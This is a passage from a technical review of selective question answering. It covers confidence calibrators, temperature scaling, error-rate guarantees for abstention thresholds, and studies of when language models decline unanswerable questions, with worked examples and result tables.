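The last row assumes that every right answer ranks above every wrong one. On average, the reader answered 59.9% of the questions in a mixture correctly. With this ranking, a system could show all of those answers and then add wrong ones until they made up a fifth of the total, which would cover 59.9 / 0.8 = 74.9% of the questions. No confidence score can exceed that without a more accurate reader.

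At 80% accuracy, MaxProb lets the system answer 482 of 1,000 questions, 386 of them correctly. The calibrator lets it answer 561, about 449 of them correctly. This gain is useful, but it is less than a third of what the best possible ranking would add, and users also see about 16 more wrong answers. The calibrator improves coverage mainly by answering more of the SQuAD questions, and only 60% of the answers shown on unfamiliar questions are right, even though overall accuracy is 80%.

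Kamath and colleagues tested the calibrator with different inputs removed. Removing all the probabilities hurt most, lowering coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 24.6%. Removing passage length had the next largest effect, lowering coverage to 51.7%. Coverage fell to 54.3% without the second to fifth probabilities and only to 55.5% without the top probability, presumably because the other four largely determine the top one.

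Longer passages contain more candidate spans, so it makes sense for the calibrator to use passage length. But the datasets also differ in typical length, so the calibrator may partly be learning which dataset a question comes from. That information would be useless, or even misleading, in a document collection where length is unrelated to difficulty.

The calibrator beat MaxProb for every pair of datasets, and by a wider margin when the two were similar. The gains were largest between TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets. Gains on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, were small whichever dataset it was paired with. The advantage also almost disappeared when the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones, so this kind of calibrator is mainly useful when the system receives a mixture of both.

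If labelled questions from the real source are available, training the reader on them works better than using them to train a calibrator. In that setting, MaxProb with the retrained reader had an area under the risk-coverage curve of 16.4, compared with 17.9 for a calibrator.

Kamath and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar questions directly. They gave the same random forest the same seven inputs but trained it to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. Coverage at 80% accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 48.2% for MaxProb, because a system using this score tends to abstain on unfamiliar questions, many of which the reader gets right.

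### Repeating the prediction with dropout

*Dropout* switches off randomly chosen units in a network during training. Leaving it on when the reader answers questions makes its output vary from run to run, and the variation can indicate uncertainty. Kamath and colleagues ran the reader with 30 random patterns of dropout and tried two confidence scores, the mean of the chosen span's probability and the negative of its variance.

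The answer's average probability across dropout runs gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the calibrator without dropout. A calibrator that used both dropout scores reached 60.0%, the best result in the study. The variance alone gave only 24.5%. One likely reason is that a span with a probability of about 0.1 in every run has almost no variance, so it counts as reliable by this measure.

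Thirty runs take 30 times as much computation as one, and the method needs access to the inside of the network, which a paid service may not provide. It increases coverage by about four points over the ordinary calibrator, and makes most sense when the system receives few questions and errors have serious consequences.

### Confident errors that were acceptable answers

Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 of the 1,000 errors to which the calibrator assigned the highest confidence. When the calibrator was trained on NewsQA and tested on TriviaQA, 62% of the inspected errors were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans that should have counted as correct. When it was tested on HotpotQA instead, 34% were.

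Some of the apparent underconfidence was also justified. In 25% of the TriviaQA questions where the system withheld a right answer, the paragraph didn't contain enough evidence for it. In 65% of the HotpotQA cases, the right answer was the only plausible span in the passage, so the reader could have found it by guessing.

These samples come from the extremes, so we can't apply the percentages to all errors, but a strict threshold operates at those extremes. If a third of the most confident "errors" are acceptable answers, a threshold chosen by exact match will withhold more answers than necessary. It's worth having a person check the confident errors before moving the threshold to exclude them.

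### Low confidence and unanswerable questions

Kamath and colleagues found that confidence scores detected unanswerable questions poorly in a test on 4,000 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set. They treated a question as unanswerable whenever the confidence was below a threshold, and chose the threshold that gave the best EM. The calibrator scored 54.0 EM and MaxProb 53.1, while declining every question would have scored 48.9.

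Conversely, they tested whether learning to recognize unanswerable questions helps a reader abstain on unfamiliar ones. Training the reader on SQuAD 2.0 instead of SQuAD 1.1 made no meaningful difference to the area under the risk-coverage curve, which went from 18.47 to 18.38 for the calibrator and from 20.54 to 20.81 for MaxProb.

A builder can't assume that solving the problem of unanswerable questions will also solve that of unfamiliar ones, or vice versa. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions closely resemble its answerable ones, and a softmax over spans doesn't indicate when every span is wrong. In the mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the unfamiliar ones all had answers, so the ability to detect a missing answer helped a reader little. If a system will face both problems, the data used to train and test its confidence score should include both kinds of question.

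Chakravarti and Sil (2021), in *Towards Confident Machine Reading Comprehension*, used a calibrator called MR.C to decide when a reader should abstain. They trained an ALBERT reader on 90% of SQuAD 2.0's training questions, then trained the calibrator on the reader's answers to the remaining 10%. They counted the reader as right if its answer matched the reference or if it correctly declined to answer. MR.C uses the probabilities of the top spans, how much those spans overlap, how rare the question's words are, and the no-answer score.

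The most influential input in Chakravarti and Sil's method measures how poorly the question fits the passage. They treat the reader's chosen span as the correct answer, compute the training loss, and find its gradient with respect to each question word. Large gradients seem to mark the words that the passage supports least.

In one example, the reader was asked which government structure the Aztecs and the Incas had in common. It answered "absolute monarchy" with a score of 0.94, although the passage describes only the Incas. MR.C lowered the score to 0.41. In another, the reader gave 0.35 as the minimum water-cement ratio for a workable concrete mix, with a score of 0.81, although the passage says that concrete with that ratio may not mix thoroughly. MR.C lowered that score to 0.19.

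The table gives the AUROC of each score as a percentage, where guessing gives 50.

| Reader trained on | Tested on | Reader's own score | MR.C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD 2.0 | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | 55.4 | 65.9 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions, short answers | 92.5 | 92.6 |

After the move to Natural Questions, the reader's own score was not much better than guessing, even though Chakravarti and Sil supplied the right paragraph where there was one. MR.C helped most in this setting, raising F1 from 62.0 to 68.2 by better deciding when to decline. When the reader had trained on Natural Questions, MR.C gave no measurable improvement on short answers. Most of these questions are unanswerable, and the reader had already learned to recognize the unanswerable ones.

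### Giving the calibrator the question and passage

A calibrator given only probabilities and lengths can't detect whether the question mentions a rare name or shares few words with the passage. Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore added the reader's representation of the question and passage, the average of its final word vectors, to the calibrator's inputs. They also machine-translated the question or the passage into French or German and back, and added the average vector for the reworded version.

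The table compares this method with Kamath and colleagues' inputs, including dropout. The calibrator was trained on the same kind of data as the test for the "similar" columns and on other datasets for the "different" columns. All figures are coverage at 80% accuracy.

| Test | Earlier inputs, similar | With vectors, similar | Earlier inputs, different | With vectors, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
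| Ordinary questions | 53.4% | 60.7% | 51.5% | 57.6% |
| Distractor sentences | 25.4% | 37.3% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 31.7% | 35.9% | 29.6% | 32.9% |

On distractor sentences, the vectors added 12 points when the calibrator had trained on similar distractors and only 3 when it hadn't. This suggests the calibrator mostly learned what those distractors look like rather than a general way to recognize that a sentence had misled the reader. On ordinary questions, most of the gain remained even when the calibrator had trained on different data.

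Zhang and colleagues also trained a calibrator on the output of a general BERT model, with no access to the reader's vectors or probabilities. On a mixture of SQuAD and HotpotQA, it correctly predicted whether the reader was right in 63.5% of cases, compared with 58.2% for MaxProb. This result is less impressive because the reader does better on SQuAD than on HotpotQA, so a calibrator can predict a good deal just by recognizing the dataset. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the average vectors from their own reader, the two datasets were almost completely separate, while right and wrong answers were much harder to tell apart.

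Their results also show why AUROC can't be used to choose between two readers. In a test without supplied passages, T5, which generates its answers, had an AUROC of 86.6% using its likelihood score, and an extractive reader had 74.5%. But coverage at 80% accuracy was 10.4% for T5 and 28.9% for the extractive reader. T5 answered only 25.5% of the questions correctly, so even a perfect ranking would have given it a coverage of 32%. The extractive reader answered 41.0% correctly, which allows coverage of up to 51%.

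### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the cheapest way to correct confidence scores. It divides every span score by a constant τ, called the temperature, before the softmax:

P(span j) = exp(s_j / τ) / Σ exp(s_k / τ).

A temperature τ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. With the span scores of 6, 2 and 1 used earlier, the top span has a probability of 0.98 at τ = 1, 0.82 at τ = 2 and 0.60 at τ = 4. The chosen answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same. The builder usually picks the τ that gives the lowest loss on held-out data.

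Loss is hard to use for choosing τ when the passages come from a search, because the candidate spans may include no right answer, or several. Si and colleagues therefore chose the τ with the lowest calibration error. This cut their reader's calibration error on Natural Questions from 48.2 points to 2.7. When they moved the same reader to SQuAD, the error fell from 62.7 points to 13.5.

These figures are weak evidence of how well a reader's confidence can guide abstention. Si and colleagues gave every answer the same confidence, equal to the reader's accuracy on the development set, which leaves no way to choose which questions to abstain on. The calibration error on Natural Questions was still lower than with temperature scaling, at 2.0 points compared with 4.7.

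Temperature scaling can change the ranking slightly when questions have different numbers of competing spans. For example:

| | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top span leads one competitor by 2 points | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Top span leads two competitors by 3 points each | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The order of the two answers reverses. A reversal like this can help or harm, so the builder should redraw the risk-coverage curve after scaling and choose the threshold again.

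The right temperature also depends on the data. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tuned the temperature for a version of T5 on one group of multiple-choice datasets and tested it on another. The tuning gave a temperature of 1.35, but the best value for the test data was 1.13, so the scaling flattened the probabilities too much. On extractive questions, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error only from 11.4 points to 10.7, and a set of decision trees with a few extra inputs lowered it to 10.3. Jiang and colleagues suspect that spans found automatically in a passage are harder to calibrate than hand-written multiple-choice options.

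Si and colleagues' alternative, ConsCal, uses information that the final scores lack by comparing the answers of five copies of the reader saved during training. If enough of the copies agree with the final one, the confidence is 1, and otherwise it is 0. In one example, the reader was given a passage about Urge Overkill covering a Neil Diamond song and asked who sang it in *Pulp Fiction*. The early copies answered "Urge Overkill", but the final one answered "Neil Diamond" with a confidence of 0.93. Temperature scaling lowered this to 0.58, and ConsCal lowered it to 0.

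Si and colleagues tested whether this helps people by asking 20 annotators to judge whether the reader's answers to 100 questions were right. Their judgments had an F1 of 0.46 with no confidence score, 0.48 with the raw score, 0.54 after temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. Following ConsCal every time would have scored 0.64, so overruling it made people's decisions worse. With only five annotators per condition, the smaller differences are uncertain. ConsCal's score is either 0 or 1, so a builder who needs an adjustable threshold would have to use the number of agreeing copies instead.

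### Guarantees on the error rate

A threshold that gives an error rate of 10% on labelled data may give a higher one in use, even on the same kind of questions. The difference is partly due to chance and partly due to choosing the threshold for its low error rate on the labelled data.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, measured how often this happens. They tested two language models on CoQA (conversational questions about passages) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). They wanted at most 15% of accepted answers to be wrong, and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. The ranges cover the four combinations of model and dataset.

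| Rule for the threshold | Splits with more than 15% errors | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the more confident half | 68–93% | 50% |
| Answer as many as possible with at most 15% errors on the labelled data | 61–72% | 56–67% |
| Same, but with a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 15% | 1–3% | 35–55% |
| Same, but with a Hoeffding upper bound of 15% | 0–1% | 30–49% |

The obvious rule, in the second row, fails more than half the time. An *upper confidence bound* fixes this by estimating how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the number of errors observed. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution. The Hoeffding bound uses a looser formula, so it leads to more rejected answers. *COIN* (2025) also sets its threshold with upper bounds.

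Lin and Dong propose a less strict rule of their own, but Clopper-Pearson is the safer choice. Their rule answered about seven percentage points more of the questions and missed the target in 7% to 14% of splits. It is guaranteed to meet the target only as the labelled set becomes very large. As printed, it also rejects every answer unless several tie for the highest confidence. The rule goes through the n labelled answers from most to least confident, keeping a running total that falls by 0.15/n for each right answer and rises by 0.85/n for each wrong one. The highest total so far, plus 0.85/(n + 1), must not exceed zero, but after one answer the total is −0.15/n at best, which is already too high.

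Another approach, *conformal risk control*, limits the average loss instead of giving a bound that holds with high probability. It works for any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026). The error rate among accepted answers doesn't meet this condition. In the table of five answers, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removed a correct answer and raised the error rate. Bai and Jin's *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) avoids this problem by using hypothesis tests to control the risk among accepted cases with a limited number of examples.

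In their basic form, all these guarantees assume that the labelled examples and future questions come from the same source. More exactly, the two must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. Kamath and colleagues' mixtures show that when this assumption fails, a threshold that is right for one mix can be badly wrong for another. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on held-out data, but explicitly claims no guarantee if the distribution shifts.

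Bai and Jin's method can be extended to such shifts. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) add a minimum coverage, because a system could otherwise meet its error limit by answering almost nothing. Their method estimates the error rate from labelled questions from the old source, giving more weight to the kinds that are common in the new source. It estimates coverage from unlabelled questions from the new source. If it can't confirm that both limits are met, it certifies no threshold.

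The method needs several assumptions:

- A given question and passage must have the same chance of a wrong answer in both sources, so only the mix of questions may change.
- No kind of question may be more than a fixed number of times as common in the new source as in the old one.
- The builder must divide the questions into groups beforehand, and within each group the ratio between the two sources must be constant.

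The groups would have to separate familiar from unfamiliar material as well as dividing questions by confidence, because Kamath and colleagues' reader was right 80% of the time on one source and 45% on another at the same MaxProb. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, no amount of data is enough without the third assumption or something like it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a shift from SQuAD to NewsQA, with a limit of 10% errors, a minimum coverage of 60% and two language models as readers. It refused in all 2,000 runs. An ordinary threshold without the safeguards almost always appeared to succeed with Llama-3-8B, but 27.8% of the answers were wrong. The refusals seem justified, because when the researchers checked the test answers afterwards, the highest coverage with at most 10% errors was about 5% for Llama-3-8B and 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. More labelled data would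 not have helped either model reach 60%.

The method can also fail to certify a threshold when a good one exists. In simulations with 1,024 settings, it certified a threshold in only 8, while a version given the exact difference between the sources certified one in 583. Labelling questions from the new source is usually more practical, because the ordinary upper bounds then apply.

### Choosing a threshold and monitoring it

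1. Set the highest acceptable error rate and the lowest useful coverage, then check that they are compatible. Coverage can't exceed the reader's accuracy divided by the required accuracy. If the reader is right on 50% of users' questions and 90% of the answers shown must be right, the limit is 56%, even with a perfect score. If that's too low, the system needs a better reader.

2. Label a random sample of real questions, including unanswerable ones, and count any answer to an unanswerable question as wrong. Accept valid alternative answers. Keep the questions used to train a calibrator or tune a temperature separate from those used to choose the threshold.

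3. Draw the risk-coverage curve for MaxProb and for a simple calibrator. If the calibrator doesn't clearly raise coverage at the required accuracy, use MaxProb. Draw separate curves for each type of document or user as well, since a good average can hide a group with many errors.

4. Choose a few candidate thresholds before looking at the results, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate for each. To keep the overall chance of a mistake at 5%, divide it among the thresholds. With three thresholds, each bound should have a confidence of 98.3%. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labelled questions and a limit of 10% errors:

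| Threshold | Answers shown | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 13 | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| 0.8 | 450 | 34 | 7.6% | 10.7% |
| 0.6 | 600 | 66 | 11.0% | 14.0% |

Only the 0.9 threshold is safe to use. If the builder labelled another 1,000 questions and the error rate at 0.8 stayed the same, the upper bound on that rate would fall to 9.7% and coverage could rise from 30% to 45%. Strict limits need many labels because, even with no errors, it takes 59 correct answers to show with 95% confidence that a single threshold's error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

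5. Apply the same check to each important group. If a group fails and the system can recognize its questions in use, give that group a higher threshold or withhold its answers.

6. Once the system is running, record its coverage and the distribution of its confidence scores. A sudden change in either suggests that the questions or documents have changed. Steady coverage is weaker evidence that all is well, because MaxProb can stay high while accuracy falls.

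7. Regularly label a random sample of the answers shown. With 200 answers and a true error rate of 10%, 28 or more will be wrong only about 5% of the time, so that many errors is a reasonable alarm. If the rate has risen to 15%, a sample of this size will set off the alarm about 70% of the time. Label some withheld answers too, to find out how many right ones users are missing.

8. Choose the threshold again after any change to the reader, the search engine, the length of the passages or the number of candidate spans in the softmax. Each of these can change what a score of 0.9 means, even if the reader's answers stay the same.

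## Using a language model as the reader

A span reader chooses from a fixed list, which may include a no-answer option. A generative language model, such as Claude or Llama, takes the passage and question as one text and writes a continuation, which may copy the passage, rephrase it, draw on facts learned in training or state that the passage doesn't contain the answer. Because the model has no fixed list to choose from, the builder needs other ways to measure confidence and to get the model to decline.

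### Confidence without a list of spans

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, a softmax over the whole vocabulary gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model answers the treaty question with "Bald Eagle Protection Act", and the four words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.55. Confidence scores often average the logarithms instead, so that long answers don't automatically score lower. Here, that average is equivalent to a probability of 0.86 per word. But the last three words are almost certain after "Bald" because they complete a familiar name, so they raise the average without making the answer more likely to be right.

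A refusal can also take many forms. "Unanswerable" and "The passage doesn't name the treaty" both decline the question but start with different tokens, and "The" could also begin an answer, so no single number serves as the no-answer score. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from search results, also counts premise denials, in which the model rejects an assumption in the question. These made up 13.8% of responses to unanswerable questions when the model worked from a single search. A program that looks only for a stock refusal could count some of them as answers. The prompt can prevent this by requiring one fixed reply, such as an empty list, whenever the passage lacks the answer.

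### How often current models decline

In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) used such a reply to test models on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of the unanswerable questions. Three open-weight models without extra training answered between 28.9% and 51.1%.

The two stronger models may be better than those figures suggest. A separate language model, without access to the labels, judged their answers to "unanswerable" questions and accepted more than 90% of them as supported by the passage. The accepted answers cover roughly 8% to 10% of all the unanswerable questions, close to the 7% that Rajpurkar and colleagues found to be answerable in their sample of 100. Many of the apparent errors could therefore be labelling mistakes. But the judge might accept the same plausible wrong answers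 as the models, and Sekharan and colleagues don't treat its judgments as proof that the labels are wrong.

In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested 13 models, some of them newer, on 614 questions about radiology reports. Physicians wrote the questions without seeing the reports, so the 154 unanswerable ones arose naturally. The table shows results for seven of the models when the prompt contained no examples.

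| Model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | F1 on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7% | 12.8% | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.3% | 10.0% | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 8.3% | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2% | 5.7% | 71.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.9% | 9.6% | 70.1 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22.7% | 6.1% | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.0% | 13.0% | 67.6 |

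The newer Claude models didn't give fewer false answers than Sonnet 4.5, though with 154 questions the differences could be due to chance. Opus 5 declined the fewest answerable questions of the 13 models. Sonnet 4.5 and Maverick had almost the same F1, but Maverick answered nearly twice as many unanswerable questions.

Smaller models do much worse without training. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two of them on SQuAD 2.0 by distillation, in which a student model writes answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of a stronger teacher. They added a second teacher that is weaker than the student. Their method changes a token's probability only when the student's value lies between those of the two teachers, raising it if the strong teacher's value is the higher of the two and lowering it if the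 weak teacher's is. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model correctly declined.

| | Student: Qwen3-1.7B | Student: Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55.68% | 46.24% |
| Weak teacher | 30.63% | 8.53% |
| Strong teacher | 62.32% | 69.50% |
| Best result from ordinary distillation | 69.86% | 70.58% |
| Distillation with both teachers | 71.59% | 73.04% |

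Most of the improvement comes from distillation itself, since the second teacher adds only about two points. Judging from the overall scores, F1 on answerable questions rose from about 76 to 83 for Qwen and slipped from about 75 to 73 for Llama, so the students didn't just abstain more often. Both still score below the ordinary BERT reader in the Retro-Reader experiments of 2020, which scored 83.0 on the unanswerable questions in the same development set. A small language model is therefore not clearly better than a well-trained span reader.

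### Right, wrong and unanswerable

It would be convenient if one confidence threshold could catch both unanswerable questions and wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this by sorting a model's answers into three groups instead of two:

- correct answers to answerable questions (C)
- wrong answers to answerable questions (W)
- any answers to unanswerable questions (U)

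In the earlier examples from the conservation passage, the answer "1929" for the year the Bald Eagle Protection Act became law belongs in W, and any name given for the 1937 treaty belongs in U.

The questions in Wagner's study don't come with a passage. The main set, SelfAware, mixes factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, such as philosophical questions. The study can show how different signals behave, but its figures don't measure error rates on questions that come with a passage.

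Wagner gave each of the five models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5) up to 150 questions of each kind and recorded two signals. The first, output confidence, combined the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with the entropy of the first token. The second was the *hidden state*, the vector inside the network at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Wagner then used logistic regressions to predict from each signal whether an answer was right (C against W) and whether a question was answerable (C and W against U). The table gives the AUROC, where guessing scores 0.50.

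| Signal and task | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, right or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence, answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, right or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Confidence predicts errors fairly well in most of the models but is a poor predictor of whether a question has an answer. The hidden state separates answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, and in the larger models it also predicts whether the answer is correct.

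Gemma's average scores show how the three groups compare. Wagner put both scores on a common scale, so only the differences between the groups are meaningful.

| | Right (C) | Wrong (W) | Unanswerable (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability score from the hidden state | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

Wrong answers to answerable questions (W) get confidence similar to that of answers to unanswerable questions (U), but their answerability scores are similar to those of correct answers (C). To check whether this was simply because C and W shared the label "answerable" in training, Wagner trained on C and U alone. The score still ranked unseen W questions above U questions 97% to 98% of the time.

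These averages also suggest that confidence predicts answerability poorly partly because the models were weak. They answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so most answerable questions were in W, where confidence is about as low as in U. A model that gets most answerable questions right should show a clearer difference in confidence between answerable and unanswerable questions, though Wagner tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

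The near-perfect results for the hidden state should also be discounted somewhat. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ from the others in subject and vocabulary. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of questions from a Reddit forum, some of which assume something false. All the questions come from the same source, so their wording is a much weaker clue to which kind they are. The ranges below cover the five models.

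| Method of detecting a false assumption | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Logistic regression on the hidden state | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of means on the hidden state | 0.74–0.78 |

The hidden state still does best, but by a smaller margin. Kamath and colleagues found in 2020 that a span reader's confidence scores detected unanswerable questions poorly, which suggests that the separation isn't limited to questions without passages.

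Wagner then tested whether the hidden state could improve a model's behaviour. Wagner used one prompt to instruct Llama to point out any false assumption instead of answering. The table compares several ways of using this prompt on 120 questions with false assumptions and 120 without.

| When Llama gets the instruction | False assumptions challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% |
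| Always | 74% | 57% |
| On 35% of questions, chosen at random | 26% | 20% |
| On the 35% with the lowest answerability scores | 42% | 14% |

When the model got the instruction with every question, it objected to more than half of the sound ones, and in one case insisted that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Using the hidden state to choose which questions got the instruction raised the share of justified challenges from 56% to 75%, but the model missed more of the false assumptions. That share is precision in the usual sense, and it rose by about a third, although Wagner describes the change as a tripling of precision.

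The last experiment set a separate threshold for each signal, so the model answered only if both its answerability score and its confidence were high enough. Wagner required upper bounds showing that the system would answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the questions it would get wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers that each policy kept.

| Policy | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
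|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 31% | 41%, limits not met |
| Answerability threshold only | 44% | 35% |
| Both thresholds | 75% | 47% |
| One threshold on a learned combination | 81% | 47%, limits not met |

For Llama, using both signals kept 12 right answers (75%) and confidence alone kept 5 (31%), but the test contained only 16 right answers from Llama. Over 100 random splits of the data, the two-threshold policy met the limits 68 times with Llama and only 18 times with Gemma. A learned combination is worth trying if the only aim is to answer more questions. Separate thresholds make more sense when someone has to set and report a limit for each kind of error.

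### Reading answerability from internal activations

The difference of means in the CREPE table is the method that *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* applied to passage questions. If h is the hidden state at one middle layer and answerable questions should score higher, the direction is

d = mean(h for answerable questions) − mean(h for unanswerable questions).

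Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector. A new question's score is the dot product of its hidden state and this unit vector. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but three invented values are enough for an example.

| Example | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | (4, 1, 1) | 1.6 |
| Answerable | (2, 3, 3) | −1.2 |
| Unanswerable | (1, 5, 3) | −3.4 |
| Unanswerable | (−1, 7, 1) | −6.2 |

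The averages are (3, 2, 2) and (0, 6, 2), so d is (3, −4, 0). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, −0.8, 0). The builder can use the median of the four scores, −2.3, as the threshold. If the hidden state for the treaty question is (2, 6, 9), its score is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 6 = −3.6, which is below the threshold, so the system declines. The third number doesn't affect the score because its average was the same for both kinds of question.

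Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared this method with two others on Qwen2.5-7B. The first was to ask the model whether the passage contained enough information, and the second was to train a LoRA adapter to make the same judgement. They tested the methods on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from several documents. The table gives the share of questions that each method classified correctly.

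| Method | SQuAD 2.0, fitted on it | SQuAD 2.0, fitted on another set | Average of all four, fitted on the same set | Average of all four, fitted on another set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model (no fitting) | 85.6% | 85.6% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Difference of means | 85.6% | 84.6% | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| LoRA adapter | 89.2% | 73.3% | 91.2% | 68.9% |

The adapter is clearly the best choice for documents like its training data and the worst for unfamiliar ones. The direction loses only about two points when applied to another dataset. On SQuAD 2.0, though, it does no better than asking the model, which requires no labels or access to the model's internals. The direction's advantage over asking comes mainly from MuSiQue, where asking was right only 54% to 59% of the time.

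The median works as a threshold here only because exactly half the questions in each set were unanswerable, so a different mix needs a different threshold. The choice of unanswerable examples used to compute the direction also matters, as Zhang and colleagues found for this kind of readout.

Luo and colleagues also trained models on answerable questions alone, which improved their answers but largely stopped them from declining questions. Using the direction to choose which questions to decline raised the share handled correctly by 23 to 48 points. Further training can also disturb the hidden states that the direction relies on. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an add-on trained for a different task lowered the direction's AUROC on SQuAD 2.0 from 0.836 to 0.782, so the direction is worth retesting after any change to the model.

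### Why a model answers instead of abstaining

A model can still answer unanswerable questions even when its hidden state separates them from answerable ones. To investigate why, *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* measures a margin just before the model writes its first token. It takes the highest raw score of any token that would start an answer and subtracts the highest score of any token that would start a refusal. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched what the model went on to write 97.6% of the time.

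The margin tends to be lower for unanswerable questions. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 across three datasets and was lowest, at 0.64, for a small Llama model on SQuAD 2.0. But the margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions on average, meaning the models favoured answering them.

Each part of the network adds a vector to a running total, so we can split the margin into contributions from individual parts. If the early layers contribute +6 and the late layers −4, the late layers have pushed towards abstaining, but the margin is still +2 and the model answers. The study repeatedly found that contributions towards answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstained, and that the push towards abstaining mostly came after that.

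To find out which parts matter, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate, and noted which gates resisted. In the median model, about 5% of the gates did. Strengthening the parts labelled as promoting abstention reduced false answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Some false answers remained even after the researchers multiplied the output of these parts by 1,000.

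One result doesn't fit the simple account of early commitment and late correction. Switching off the parts labelled as promoting answers turned abstentions into answers far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%), when it should have made the models more cautious. The labels reflect how much a part's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a part labelled as promoting answers may also help the model recognize when to decline.

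A small network trained on the contributions of these parts was 81.4% accurate at deciding whether to answer, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. Most of the gain came from answerable questions, of which it declined 12.7% instead of 32.0%. If half the questions were unanswerable, as the other averages imply, the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only from about 30% to 25%.

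Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, can state that information is missing and answer anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on problems with a missing premise. After ordinary reinforcement learning, one Qwen model noticed the omission in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%. Training the model to judge first whether a problem was answerable, and to stop if it judged that it wasn't, made it abstain almost every time it noticed the omission.

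### Adding an unanswerable example to the prompt

An easier way to encourage abstention is to put an example of it in the prompt. Sinha and McDonald started with two answerable examples, then added an unanswerable one, which paired a question about gallbladder stones with a report describing a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. The correct reply was that the answer isn't in the report.

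On average, the 13 models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (14.3%, down from 17.1%) but declined to answer more of the answerable ones (14.2%, up from 10.5%). The quality of the answers they still gave didn't change.

The example made the models abstain more often, but not noticeably more selectively. They withdrew 272 answers to answerable questions. Without the example, these answers had an average F1 of 70.1, compared with 74.5 for the answers they kept, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About 207 of the withdrawn answers had an F1 of at least 50. The models also gave 55 fewer false answers, 34 of them from LLaMA 4 Scout. On these figures, the example is worth using only if a false answer does nearly four times as much harm as withholding a reasonable one.

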